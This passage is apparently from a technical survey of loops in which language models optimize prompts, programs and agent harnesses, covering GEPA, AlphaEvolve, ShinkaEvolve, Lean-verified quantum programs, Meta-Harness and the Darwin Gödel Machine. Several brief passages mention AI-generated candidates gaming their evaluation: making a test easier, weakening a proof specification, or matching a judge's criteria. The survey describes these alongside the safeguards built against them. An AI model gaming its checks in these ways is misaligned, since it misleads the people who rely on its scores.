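GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and led by six points on average. Most of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the evaluator's feedback to the proposer listed the documents the search had missed. GRPO learned only from the score, so the experiment compares different amounts of information as well as different learning methods. On the two mathematics benchmarks, GEPA led by less than a point on one and lost by six points on the other.

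GRPO might also have improved with longer training, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained only a small set of added weights in the main comparison, but updating all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The results are good evidence that written feedback helps a system learn from a few thousand attempts, but weaker evidence about which method would do best with no limit on attempts.

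GEPA also did better than earlier prompt optimizers. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average over the same six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 59.1 with TextGrad and to 65.2 with GEPA, on about the same number of rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues credit both GEPA's design and the models' improved ability to follow instructions and reflect on their own output. If they are right, some of the problems Ma and colleagues found have faded as models improved.

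### What the new prompts contain

One of the prompts GEPA optimized is from the HotpotQA system. The model uses it to write the query for a second search, once the system has a short summary of what the first search found.

| Information | Starting prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The job | "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." | Write a query for documents that the first search missed |
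| A method | None | "Infer what broader or related entities/concepts might provide the crucial missing information" |
| A mistake to avoid | None | "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" |
| A worked case | None | If the summary covers one parish but the question is about the region, search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" |

With this prompt and others like it, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38.0 to 69.0. The starting prompt did not mention that a first search had taken place or that the query was for a search engine. A competent engineer would have included both facts, so the 31-point gain is relative to a nearly empty prompt. Still, the new text seems to contain real information about the task. Prompts that GEPA optimized with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over the six benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.0 without further changes, so they cannot consist only of phrases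 that happen to suit one model.

Sometimes the missing information is a list of names. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had the executor sort bank customers' queries into 12 categories. The starting prompt left out the category names, which appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers. A simple loop reached 37.2% accuracy on held-out queries, and GEPA reached 66.4%. In the logs, the simple loop's early edits dealt only with formatting and scored zero. Yang and Shi then added one sentence, borrowed from GEPA's approach, that told the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. The simple loop's accuracy rose to 85.6%.

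No proposer could have guessed the exact category names from general knowledge, so the feedback clearly mattered here. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a translation task whose starting prompt already listed every label.

In other cases the added information concerns the form of the answer. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on 250 held-out problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt contained instructions to output only the final answer in a box, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular style, along with a few mathematical reminders.

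Giummarra and colleagues checked every problem whose result had changed. Eighteen answers had gone from being marked wrong to being marked right, and four had gone the other way, for a net gain of 14 problems, or 5.6 points. In 12 of the 18 improvements, the model had previously reached its output limit without giving a final answer. In the other six, it had given a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as "106" where the key had "106°". They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. Getting a model to finish its answers is useful in practice, but someone who saw only the two accuracy figures could easily conclude that the model had become better at mathematics.

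Formatting can also lower scores sharply. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, into an ordinary instruction about the answer format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number.

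### Mixed results in 2026

GEPA did not improve either model's score in Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA test. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. For Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line starting prompt and returned it unchanged. A longer prompt that the researchers wrote by hand lowered both models' scores by more than two points. These results are compatible with the large HotpotQA gain that Agrawal and colleagues reported, because the two tests share little beyond their questions. Agrawal's system had to search for the articles, whereas Giummarra's models received ten paragraphs that included the two they needed, so a better prompt could not improve retrieval.

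The gain on MATH-500 carried over to Qwen3.8-27B, whose accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4%. Giummarra and colleagues did not check those answers one by one, so some of the increase may come from better mathematics.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, attribute such differences to what the executor lacks. In their account, a prompt can clear up a misunderstanding about instructions or format, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. A prompt also cannot make room for an answer that the system cuts off. When Yang and Li limited each output to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), no optimizer they tried raised the score. This depends on how tight the limit is, because in the DeepSeek result, telling the model to be brief rescued some answers under a limit of 4,096 tokens.

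The gain also depends on which model runs the prompt. On a financial-analysis task, GEPA changed Qwen3.8-flash's score by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised GPT-6's score from 0.70 to 0.89, although part of the increase came from rules that matched the judge's scoring criteria. Yang and Li normally used only 20 held-out examples, so the size of the GPT-6 gain is uncertain.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a method that never looks at errors. The proposer reads a few random training examples and writes a prompt, and the program keeps the prompt if it beats the best one so far. With GPT-4.1 mini, this method tied GEPA's average over the six benchmarks and used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on IFBench and PUPA. Chen ran the comparison once and did not give the methods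 equal budgets, so small differences mean little. The pattern still makes sense, because a few examples can show what format an answer should have but not how a search with several steps went wrong.

### Newer versions

Several 2026 methods try to get more from each round of GEPA. A minibatch of three examples exposes only a few of a prompt's weaknesses, and if the parent prompt gets all three right, the proposer has nothing to correct. *AdaGEPA* (2026) therefore chooses examples that target the parent's known weaknesses instead of drawing them at random. ESPO (2026) sorts all the failures into three to seven patterns before suggesting edits.

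*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) aims to reduce the scoring that takes up most of GEPA's budget. Its method revises several parents at once, reuses earlier responses and scores 20 candidates on the full selection set, while GEPA scores 30. Its variants came first in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. That count combines the wins of several variants, so it overstates how often any single one would beat GEPA.

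*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) replaces the fixed search procedure with an agent. The agent studies the executor's failures before it writes any prompts, and it keeps a file of lessons about which edits helped, which failed and which examples they affected. It chooses the final prompt based on the whole history, so it may not pick the one with the highest score. In one case it chose a prompt that it had never scored on the validation set. That prompt got 52.0% on a 150-question test, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is four questions, too few to show that the agent's choice was better than choosing by validation score.

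## How do models improve programs and algorithms?

A prompt's score is noisy because it depends on how the executor responds. A program needs no executor, since an ordinary computer runs the code exactly as written. The evaluator can then check whether the output is valid and measure how good it is, often within seconds. A proposer can also rewrite a few lines of code and leave the rest unchanged, so a working program can collect improvements one at a time.

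### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, kept a pool of short Python functions. It prompted a language model with some of the better ones, ran the new versions the model wrote, and added those to the pool with their scores. Some of the functions built mathematical objects, and others were rules for packing items into bins as they arrive.

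FunSearch searched for a program that builds an object rather than for the object itself. A short program can describe a very large object with a regular structure, and a small edit to the program can change the whole object in an orderly way. People can also read the program to see why the result works.

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, appeared in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

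| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no gain from larger ones | The strongest available |
| What the model reads | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, results, background material |

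The lower number of candidates matters most in practice. A loop that needs millions of attempts can only work on problems whose tests take very little computing. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

### One edit from parent to database

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a function that scores the result. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the next steps with a program that trains an image classifier.

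The loop first draws a parent from a database of everything tried so far. The parent here is a small neural network with three processing blocks. It has an accuracy of 0.862 and an average score of 0.624 over two measures. The loop also draws one or more *inspirations*, earlier programs that the proposer can borrow from but does not edit. The only inspiration here is a simpler network with an average score of 0.513.

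The proposer reads both programs with their scores and a request for a new idea. It replies that the network is too small and could use more protection against overfitting. It then writes its changes as a *diff*, a list of passages to find and the text to put in their place. One change doubles the number of processing blocks to six. The other replaces the training method with a variant that keeps the network's weights from growing too large:

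```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
return optax.adam(learning_rate)
=======
return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The software finds each passage in the parent, swaps in the new text, and sends the resulting *child* program to the evaluator. The evaluator can test the child in stages of increasing difficulty and reject it if it does badly at any stage. If the full test takes ten hours and a six-minute test first rejects 80 of every 100 candidates, testing 100 candidates takes 210 hours instead of 1,000.

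The published illustration ends before the child is scored, so suppose the child passes the quick test and averages 0.640 on the full one. It enters the database with that score, and later rounds can use it as a parent or an inspiration. Gains accumulate because the edits in those rounds start from the child's six blocks and new training method.

A child that scores below its parent may also stay in AlphaEvolve's database, which draws on two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type, much as GEPA keeps a prompt that is best on a single task. The other divides the programs into groups, called islands, that develop mostly on their own. Both prevent one early success from taking over the search.

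Two models propose edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies most of them, while the slower and stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ideas. Results on the matrix problem described below got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, left background material out of the prompt, or started every edit from the original program.

### Matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks, then using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

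Any such method corresponds to a way of splitting up a three-dimensional array T, which records how the entries of the two matrices combine to give each entry of the answer:

T = u_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ w_1 + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R.

Each of the R terms stands for one multiplication, so a sum with fewer terms gives a faster method. The weights in u combine entries of the first matrix into a single number, and those in v do the same for the second matrix. The method multiplies these two numbers, and w determines how much of the product to add to each entry of the answer.

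AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such sums, rather than writing a sum directly. It began with a standard gradient-based program. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest R reached and the share of starts that reached it. An edit that makes a good result more common raises the score even when R stays the same, so the loop can make progress before it finds a smaller R. The evaluator also rounded every weight to a whole or half number, which makes the final method exact.

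In one published example, AlphaEvolve made a chain of 15 edits to a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer scalar multiplications. The edits changed the training method, the starting weights and the settings to try, and added random noise to help exploration and a penalty that pushes weights toward whole and half numbers. Across different matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known number of multiplications in 14 cases. It cut the number by up to three, for example from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one. For two 3×3 matrices, it matched the best known number, 23.

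Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices had stood for 56 years, with two qualifications. An earlier system had found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic with two values, 0 and 1. Other methods also use fewer than 49, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices as Strassen's can. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2% at each level of recursion.

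### Results inside Google and in mathematics

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors sit idle, which leaves those processors stranded. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

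and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would take half of both resources on machine A, A scores −3. If it would take half of the processors but only a tenth of the memory on machine B, B scores −5.8. The last two terms favor machines where the job uses both resources in equal proportion, so less of either is left stranded.

The search scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best-scoring rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured it again after Google deployed it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had already been running for over a year. This is unusually good evidence because the gain held up both on new workloads and in actual use.

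Another task was to speed up a *kernel*, a small program for one core calculation, that Google uses to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces, using half of the input sizes that real users needed. The other half served as a test. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for attention, another core calculation in language models, 32% faster.

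AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but this change was less valuable because other design software independently found the same saving later in the process.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Here too it evolved search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. The programs that scored best early on tended to be those that made large gains from a crude start, while the best later programs were good at fine adjustments.

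Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record. It packed 26 circles whose radii add up to 2.6358 into a square, where the previous best total was 2.6340. It also lowered a bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Because results can be checked exactly, even a gain in the sixth decimal place counts as a record, so the share of records is a poor measure of how important each one is. Other researchers have since applied the system to theory. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites new results on how hard it is to find even approximate answers to the travelling salesman problem.

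### Fewer attempts

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and running thousands of evaluations can be expensive. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open-source system from Sakana AI designed to need far fewer. On the 26-circle problem, the system found a better packing than AlphaEvolve's after trying 150 programs.

It chooses parents by a formula that weighs quality against neglect. If program i has score F_i and has already had N_i children, its chance of selection is proportional to

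σ(λ(F_i − median score)) × 1/(1 + N_i).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ controls how strongly the score matters. With λ = 10, an invented pool of three programs would give these chances:

| Program | Score | Children | Weight for score | Weight for neglect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 38% |
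| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 40% |

A loop that always edits the best program would choose A every time. ShinkaEvolve has already edited A four times, so it more often tries the other two. In Lange and colleagues' tests, always choosing the best program gave fast progress at first but soon leveled off, while the weighted choice kept producing improvements. A version that always edited the original program, without feedback, did worst.

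ShinkaEvolve also saves evaluations by discarding near-copies before it runs them. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares it with those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The numerical comparison gave a substantial gain, but the extra judge added little. ShinkaEvolve chooses among several proposer models with a version of UCB1, the bandit algorithm described earlier, and rewards models for large improvements over the parent program. This worked slightly better than choosing models at random.

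The figure of 150 is the number of programs, each of which does a lot of searching itself. The winning program places the circles in a spiral, then adjusts them with two conventional optimization methods, so much of the numerical work happens inside a single evaluation. The language model's contribution was to find a good combination of known methods.

ShinkaEvolve improved the scores of another AI agent's strong solutions to ten programming contests by about 2.3% on average. In one contest, the improvement would have moved the solution from fifth place to second. The edits mostly stayed close to the starting programs, and Lange and colleagues see a risk that the search depends too much on them.

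Several open systems now perform about as well as AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat its published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, CodeEvolve did better than two other open systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine.

Models also waste attempts by repeating mistakes, since describing an error in the prompt does not guarantee that the next candidate avoids it. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) turn failures into restrictions that the software enforces on later candidates. They used the method to move two functions of Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, from ordinary processors to graphics chips. The share of candidates that passed the required checks rose from 55% to 90%. One of the moved functions also ran 14.9% faster than a version that experts had written for graphics chips.

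### Editing a training script

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is the simplest version of the loop. An agent edits a script that trains a model and runs it for a fixed time. It keeps the change if the result improves, discards it otherwise, and tries again. The time limit makes different edits comparable, because an edit that makes each training step more effective but slower also leaves time for fewer steps. Each attempt inherits the best script so far, so there are no islands and no choice of parent. Lange and colleagues' comparison suggests that such a loop will improve quickly at first and may then get stuck.

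Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, tried a similar task with a larger search modeled on AlphaEvolve. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between June 2024 and August 2025, human contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 175.2 seconds.

Starting from that record, OpenAI's o3 model wrote about 900 programs over 90 rounds. Each candidate first ran briefly to expose errors, and the model could try up to three times to fix it before the full test. The best program took 172.68 seconds, an improvement of 1.4%. Its main new technique was to store the largest grids of weights in a less precise number format while keeping full precision where rounding errors do more harm. The gain is small, but the previous human record had beaten the one before it by only 1.5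 seconds.

Partway through the run, Jin and colleagues began asking the model to describe an idea in words before writing any code. Far more of the programs then failed, but the ones that worked were better, and the new record came from this phase. In shorter runs with other models, Claude Sonnet 4 failed most often to produce working programs but still produced the fastest one, at 173.28 seconds. A loop that keeps the best result can tolerate many failures if detecting them takes little compute. The evaluator replaced the script's accuracy measure and data selection with fixed versions, because a program could otherwise score better by making the test easier.

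### Proof as the evaluator

Some quantum programs can't be tested by running them, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or specially restricted ones, and quantum computers large enough for the most useful ones do not exist yet. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) at Google solved this problem by having a computer check mathematical proofs about the programs.

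The researchers write a specification in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The specification states what the quantum program must do, how much error it may have and how to calculate the resources it uses. It leaves blanks for the program, its resource use and the proofs that both are correct. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon fill in the blanks, using Lean's error messages as feedback. A separate verifier compares each finished file with a frozen copy of the specification, so that agents cannot succeed by weakening what they have to prove. Teams share verified solutions and failed approaches on a wiki and criticize one another's ideas in scheduled conferences.

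For four of the five problems, the measure of resource use is the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) multiplied by the number of T gates (an especially resource-intensive operation).

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin, a common subroutine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows down particles | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
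| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The fifth problem was to search a list with several queries at once, and the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds.

Most of the arcsin gain came from operations that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, without proofs. The agents first used only these operations and cut the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the baseline. They then reduced it by another 11% with operations that are hard to check without Lean.

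The fusion result shows the value of proof more clearly, because no existing computer could run a test of that size. The agents found a way to handle the forces between particles on a grid of positions, where the laws of physics limit how many electrons can share a point. This cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also needed 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Multiplying these changes together gives roughly the reported 11.8-fold improvement. One run still needs about 100 billion T gates, while the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably manage about a million operations.

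*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reports similar progress by researchers at Harvard and Anthropic. Their models proposed circuits, and an independent evaluator checked and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer of the main resource-intensive operations than the best earlier designs.

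### Which problems suit the loop

In all these cases, an evaluator could reliably reject wrong answers and measure small differences between right ones. It compared the cost of valid programs in the quantum work, the share of starts that succeeded in the matrix search, and times down to fractions of a second in the speedrun. A proof alone would not be enough to guide the search, since it either passes or fails. If every candidate scored zero until one solved the whole problem, the proposer would have no partial progress to build on.

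A search can still succeed when candidates are slow to score, but fewer improvements can build on one another. Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to design part of a training objective for language models. Scoring each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, so they stopped after 30 rounds. The result still gave a consistent advantage when they trained a model about five times larger. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, which can't be scored automatically.

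Someone also has to build the evaluator, and estimates of that effort differ widely. Google DeepMind reported that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may arise because mathematical records are usually defined exactly, while practical goals often have requirements that people notice only when a candidate violates them. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which examines such loops in research on computer systems, predicts that human researchers will spend more of their time defining problems, suggesting starting points and interpreting the solutions.

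## How do agents improve their own strategies, memory and code without training?

An agent is partly a program, so a loop can edit any part of its harness and keep the edits that raise the agent's score. Systems that do this differ mainly in how much of the agent they can change. Some only add to a set of written lessons, others rewrite the harness code, and a few also rewrite the procedure that produces the edits.

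### Written lessons

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early example of learning through notes. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering; Qizheng Zhang et al., 2025) extends the idea across many tasks. A model reflects on each result and maintains a growing "playbook" of advice, which the agent reads before later tasks.

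The advice in a playbook does not always justify the space it takes up in the prompt. *Meta-Harness* includes a test in which a model sees labeled examples one at a time and then classifies new cases, such as by matching symptoms to diseases. ACE got 40.9% right with about 51,000 tokens of added text, while putting all the examples in the prompt got 40.8% with about 12,000.

In *PluginRSI*, Shi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested ACE on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, ACE solved 43 tasks, four more than a basic agent. It did worse than the basic agent with two Chinese models, solving four fewer tasks with Kimi-K3 and ten fewer with GLM-5.2.

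An agent can also store what it learns as code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's Codex agent wrote its own lookup and summary tools while working on office spreadsheets. The first task took 3 tool calls instead of 13 but used 16% more tokens and 55% more time. In a separate series of similar tasks, reusing the tools had saved tokens overall by the second task.

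In *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnoses each failed task and assigns the failure to one of six parts of the harness, such as memory or output handling. The system uses these written diagnoses to choose its next edit to the harness. When a new task arrives, it also retrieves similar past successes and failures and adapts the harness to that task. It solved 80.6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best fixed harness in the comparison. Huang and colleagues have not yet separated the contributions of the system's components.

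### Harness code

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), by Hu, Lu and Clune, searches over whole agents written as code. A meta-agent, which itself never changes, writes a new agent, tests it on a benchmark and adds it to an archive that it draws on for later designs.

*Meta-Harness* follows the same general plan but gives its proposer far more to read. The proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on Opus 4.6, has a folder for every earlier harness. Each folder contains the harness's source code, scores and execution traces, which record the prompts, tool calls and outputs of each run. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of traces, too many to fit in a prompt, so the proposer searches the files with terminal commands. In one optimization run, it opened between 69 and 99 files per round, about 40% of them code and 40% traces.

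Access to the full traces made a large difference in the classification task. The median candidate scored 34.6% on the search set when the proposer could read only code and scores, 34.9% when it could also read written summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it could read the full traces. The summaries apparently left out details that the proposer needed.

Meta-Harness has almost no acceptance rule during the search. A candidate only has to pass a quick check that it loads and works on a few examples. The program then scores it on the search set and archives it whatever its score. The proposer can start its next edit from any earlier harness. After a fixed number of rounds, typically about 20, the program selects the harnesses on the Pareto front, which often trades off accuracy against prompt length.

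Other systems are stricter about which changes they keep. Shi and colleagues' PluginRSI replaces its current harness only when a new one scores higher on the validation tasks. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Harness as keeping an edit only if it improves results on at least one of two groups of tasks without lowering them on the other. Like GEPA's acceptance test, these rules can discard an edit that later revisions could have built on.

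The main results for Meta-Harness are as follows, in percent.

| Test | Comparison | Comparison's score | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | ACE | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics, average of five models | No retrieved examples | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics, average of five models | Best standard retrieval method | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA, a starting harness | 74.7 | 76.4 |
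| TerminalBench-2 with Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-KIRA | 33.7 | 37.6 |

The most impressive gain is in classification, and most of it comes from a dataset of Chinese criminal cases with 215 possible charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The new harness lists every valid label, shows one relevant example of each, and places similar cases with different labels side by side. It adds less than a quarter as much text as ACE does. In mathematics, where the harness chooses solved problems to show the model, the search did little better than a standard method.

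The TerminalBench-2 figures are weaker evidence because the search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks, so they may include some of the luck that Hu and Tang measured in other loops. One hand-built agent scored higher with Opus 4.6, at 81.8%, but the researchers could not reproduce its result from the public code.

A better harness can help only if the model can use it. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta-Harness around a small Qwen model with two billion parameters. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, changing the harness matched the best result from training the weights, with far fewer attempts. On competition mathematics, changing the harness improved results by almost nothing until the researchers trained the model a little.

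### One change, from trace to score

The TerminalBench-2 search shows how a proposer can learn from failed edits. The starting harness scored 64.4% in the search log but 74.7% on the public leaderboard, so the log's scores are comparable only with one another.

In the first two rounds, the proposer fixed apparent bugs. For example, in some traces the agent finished a task and then took 15 to 40 more steps to check it. But both candidates also included a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and their scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%.

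In round three, the proposer found that the two failures shared this prompt. It inferred that the agent had been deleting files it still needed, so it restored the old prompt and tested the remaining fixes alone. The score recovered to 63.3%, slightly below the starting score. Three more edits to the agent's prompt and control flow also lowered the score.

For round seven, the proposer chose a change that left the existing code alone. The traces showed that agents often spent their first two to four turns finding out which files and programs were available. The new harness runs one command before the model's first turn and adds the results to the prompt. On an invented task, the added text might look like this:

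```
[Environment Snapshot]
Working directory: /app
Files in /app: protein.pdb, instructions.txt
Languages: Python 3.12, GCC 13
Package managers: pip, apt-get
Available memory: 8 GB
```

The edit took about 80 lines of code. If the command fails or takes more than 15 seconds, the agent continues without the snapshot. The edited version became the best candidate of the search so far, and the final harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks. Most of the gains were on tasks that needed specialist software, such as bioinformatics libraries or chess engines, where an early wrong guess about what was installed could use up the agent's limited turns. The overall gain with Opus 4.6 was 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

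### Choices made before the loop starts

These loops are still difficult to set up. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimization, even for tuning prompts. Adoption may have grown since then, but software for building such loops was already widely available. Nie and colleagues argue that the obstacle is the choices engineers have to make before the loop starts, often with little guidance.

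One choice is the *starting artifact*, the code or prompt that the loop first edits. On two machine-learning contests, the researchers started with either one large function or several smaller ones that had equivalent instructions. In a contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the best of five runs from several functions beat 86.6% of the entries on the public leaderboard, compared with 72.7% for the best of five from one function. In a contest on house prices, one function did better, with its best of five runs beating 75.6% of entries, compared with 54.6% for several functions. Average accuracies in the spaceship contest were almost identical, so the starting code mattered much less to a typical run there.

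The *credit horizon* is how much of a long attempt the proposer sees before each update. Nie and colleagues had a model improve programs that play Atari games, updating them either after every move or after a longer stretch of play. Waiting longer worked better in four games, including Space Invaders, where a shot hits its target only later, while updating after every move worked better in the other four.

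Engineers also have to choose how many separate attempts to show the proposer at once, which Nie and colleagues call *experience batching*. GEPA shows three. In tests with batches of one, three or five, larger batches often sped up early progress, but progress could then level off, and the best size differed between tasks. The researchers found a simple rule for dividing a fixed amount of context between more attempts and longer ones. They set the rule using command-line tasks, and on software-engineering tasks it came within 1% of the best configuration they tried.

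*Meta-Harness* reports a similar dependence on setup. Revising the proposer's written instructions affected search quality more than changing the number of rounds or candidates did. The paper therefore recommends that a person refine those instructions by hand, using several short trial runs, before the automated search begins.

### Rewriting the improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) moves part of this work inside the loop. Its central component is an *improver*, a short program that takes a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a better solution. The first improver prompts the model for several new versions and keeps the best.

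An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also be the solution that needs improving. Its score û is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Each round gives the current improver its own code and this score:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The new program I_t carries out the next round. The improver thus rewrites its own code, while the model, the tasks and the scoring function stay fixed. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. One kept the three best solutions and sometimes tried a less obvious option.

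Average performance on new instances of the training task rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The task was to predict whether a hidden subset of the digits in a string of 0s and 1s had an odd sum, given examples with some wrong labels.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead.

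The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. At each step, the DGM picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines its own test results, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code to create a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

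So the agent that writes the edit is itself a version of the agent being improved. The language model, the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. After 80 steps, the agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it could make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

The table below gives starting and final scores in percent. The STOP scores compare the first improver with one obtained after four rounds, on tasks not used in the search.

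| System | Benchmark | Start | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Hidden-subset task without wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| STOP | Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| STOP | Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| STOP | Distances between strings in a grid | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| STOP | Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| DGM | SWE-bench Verified, subset of up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
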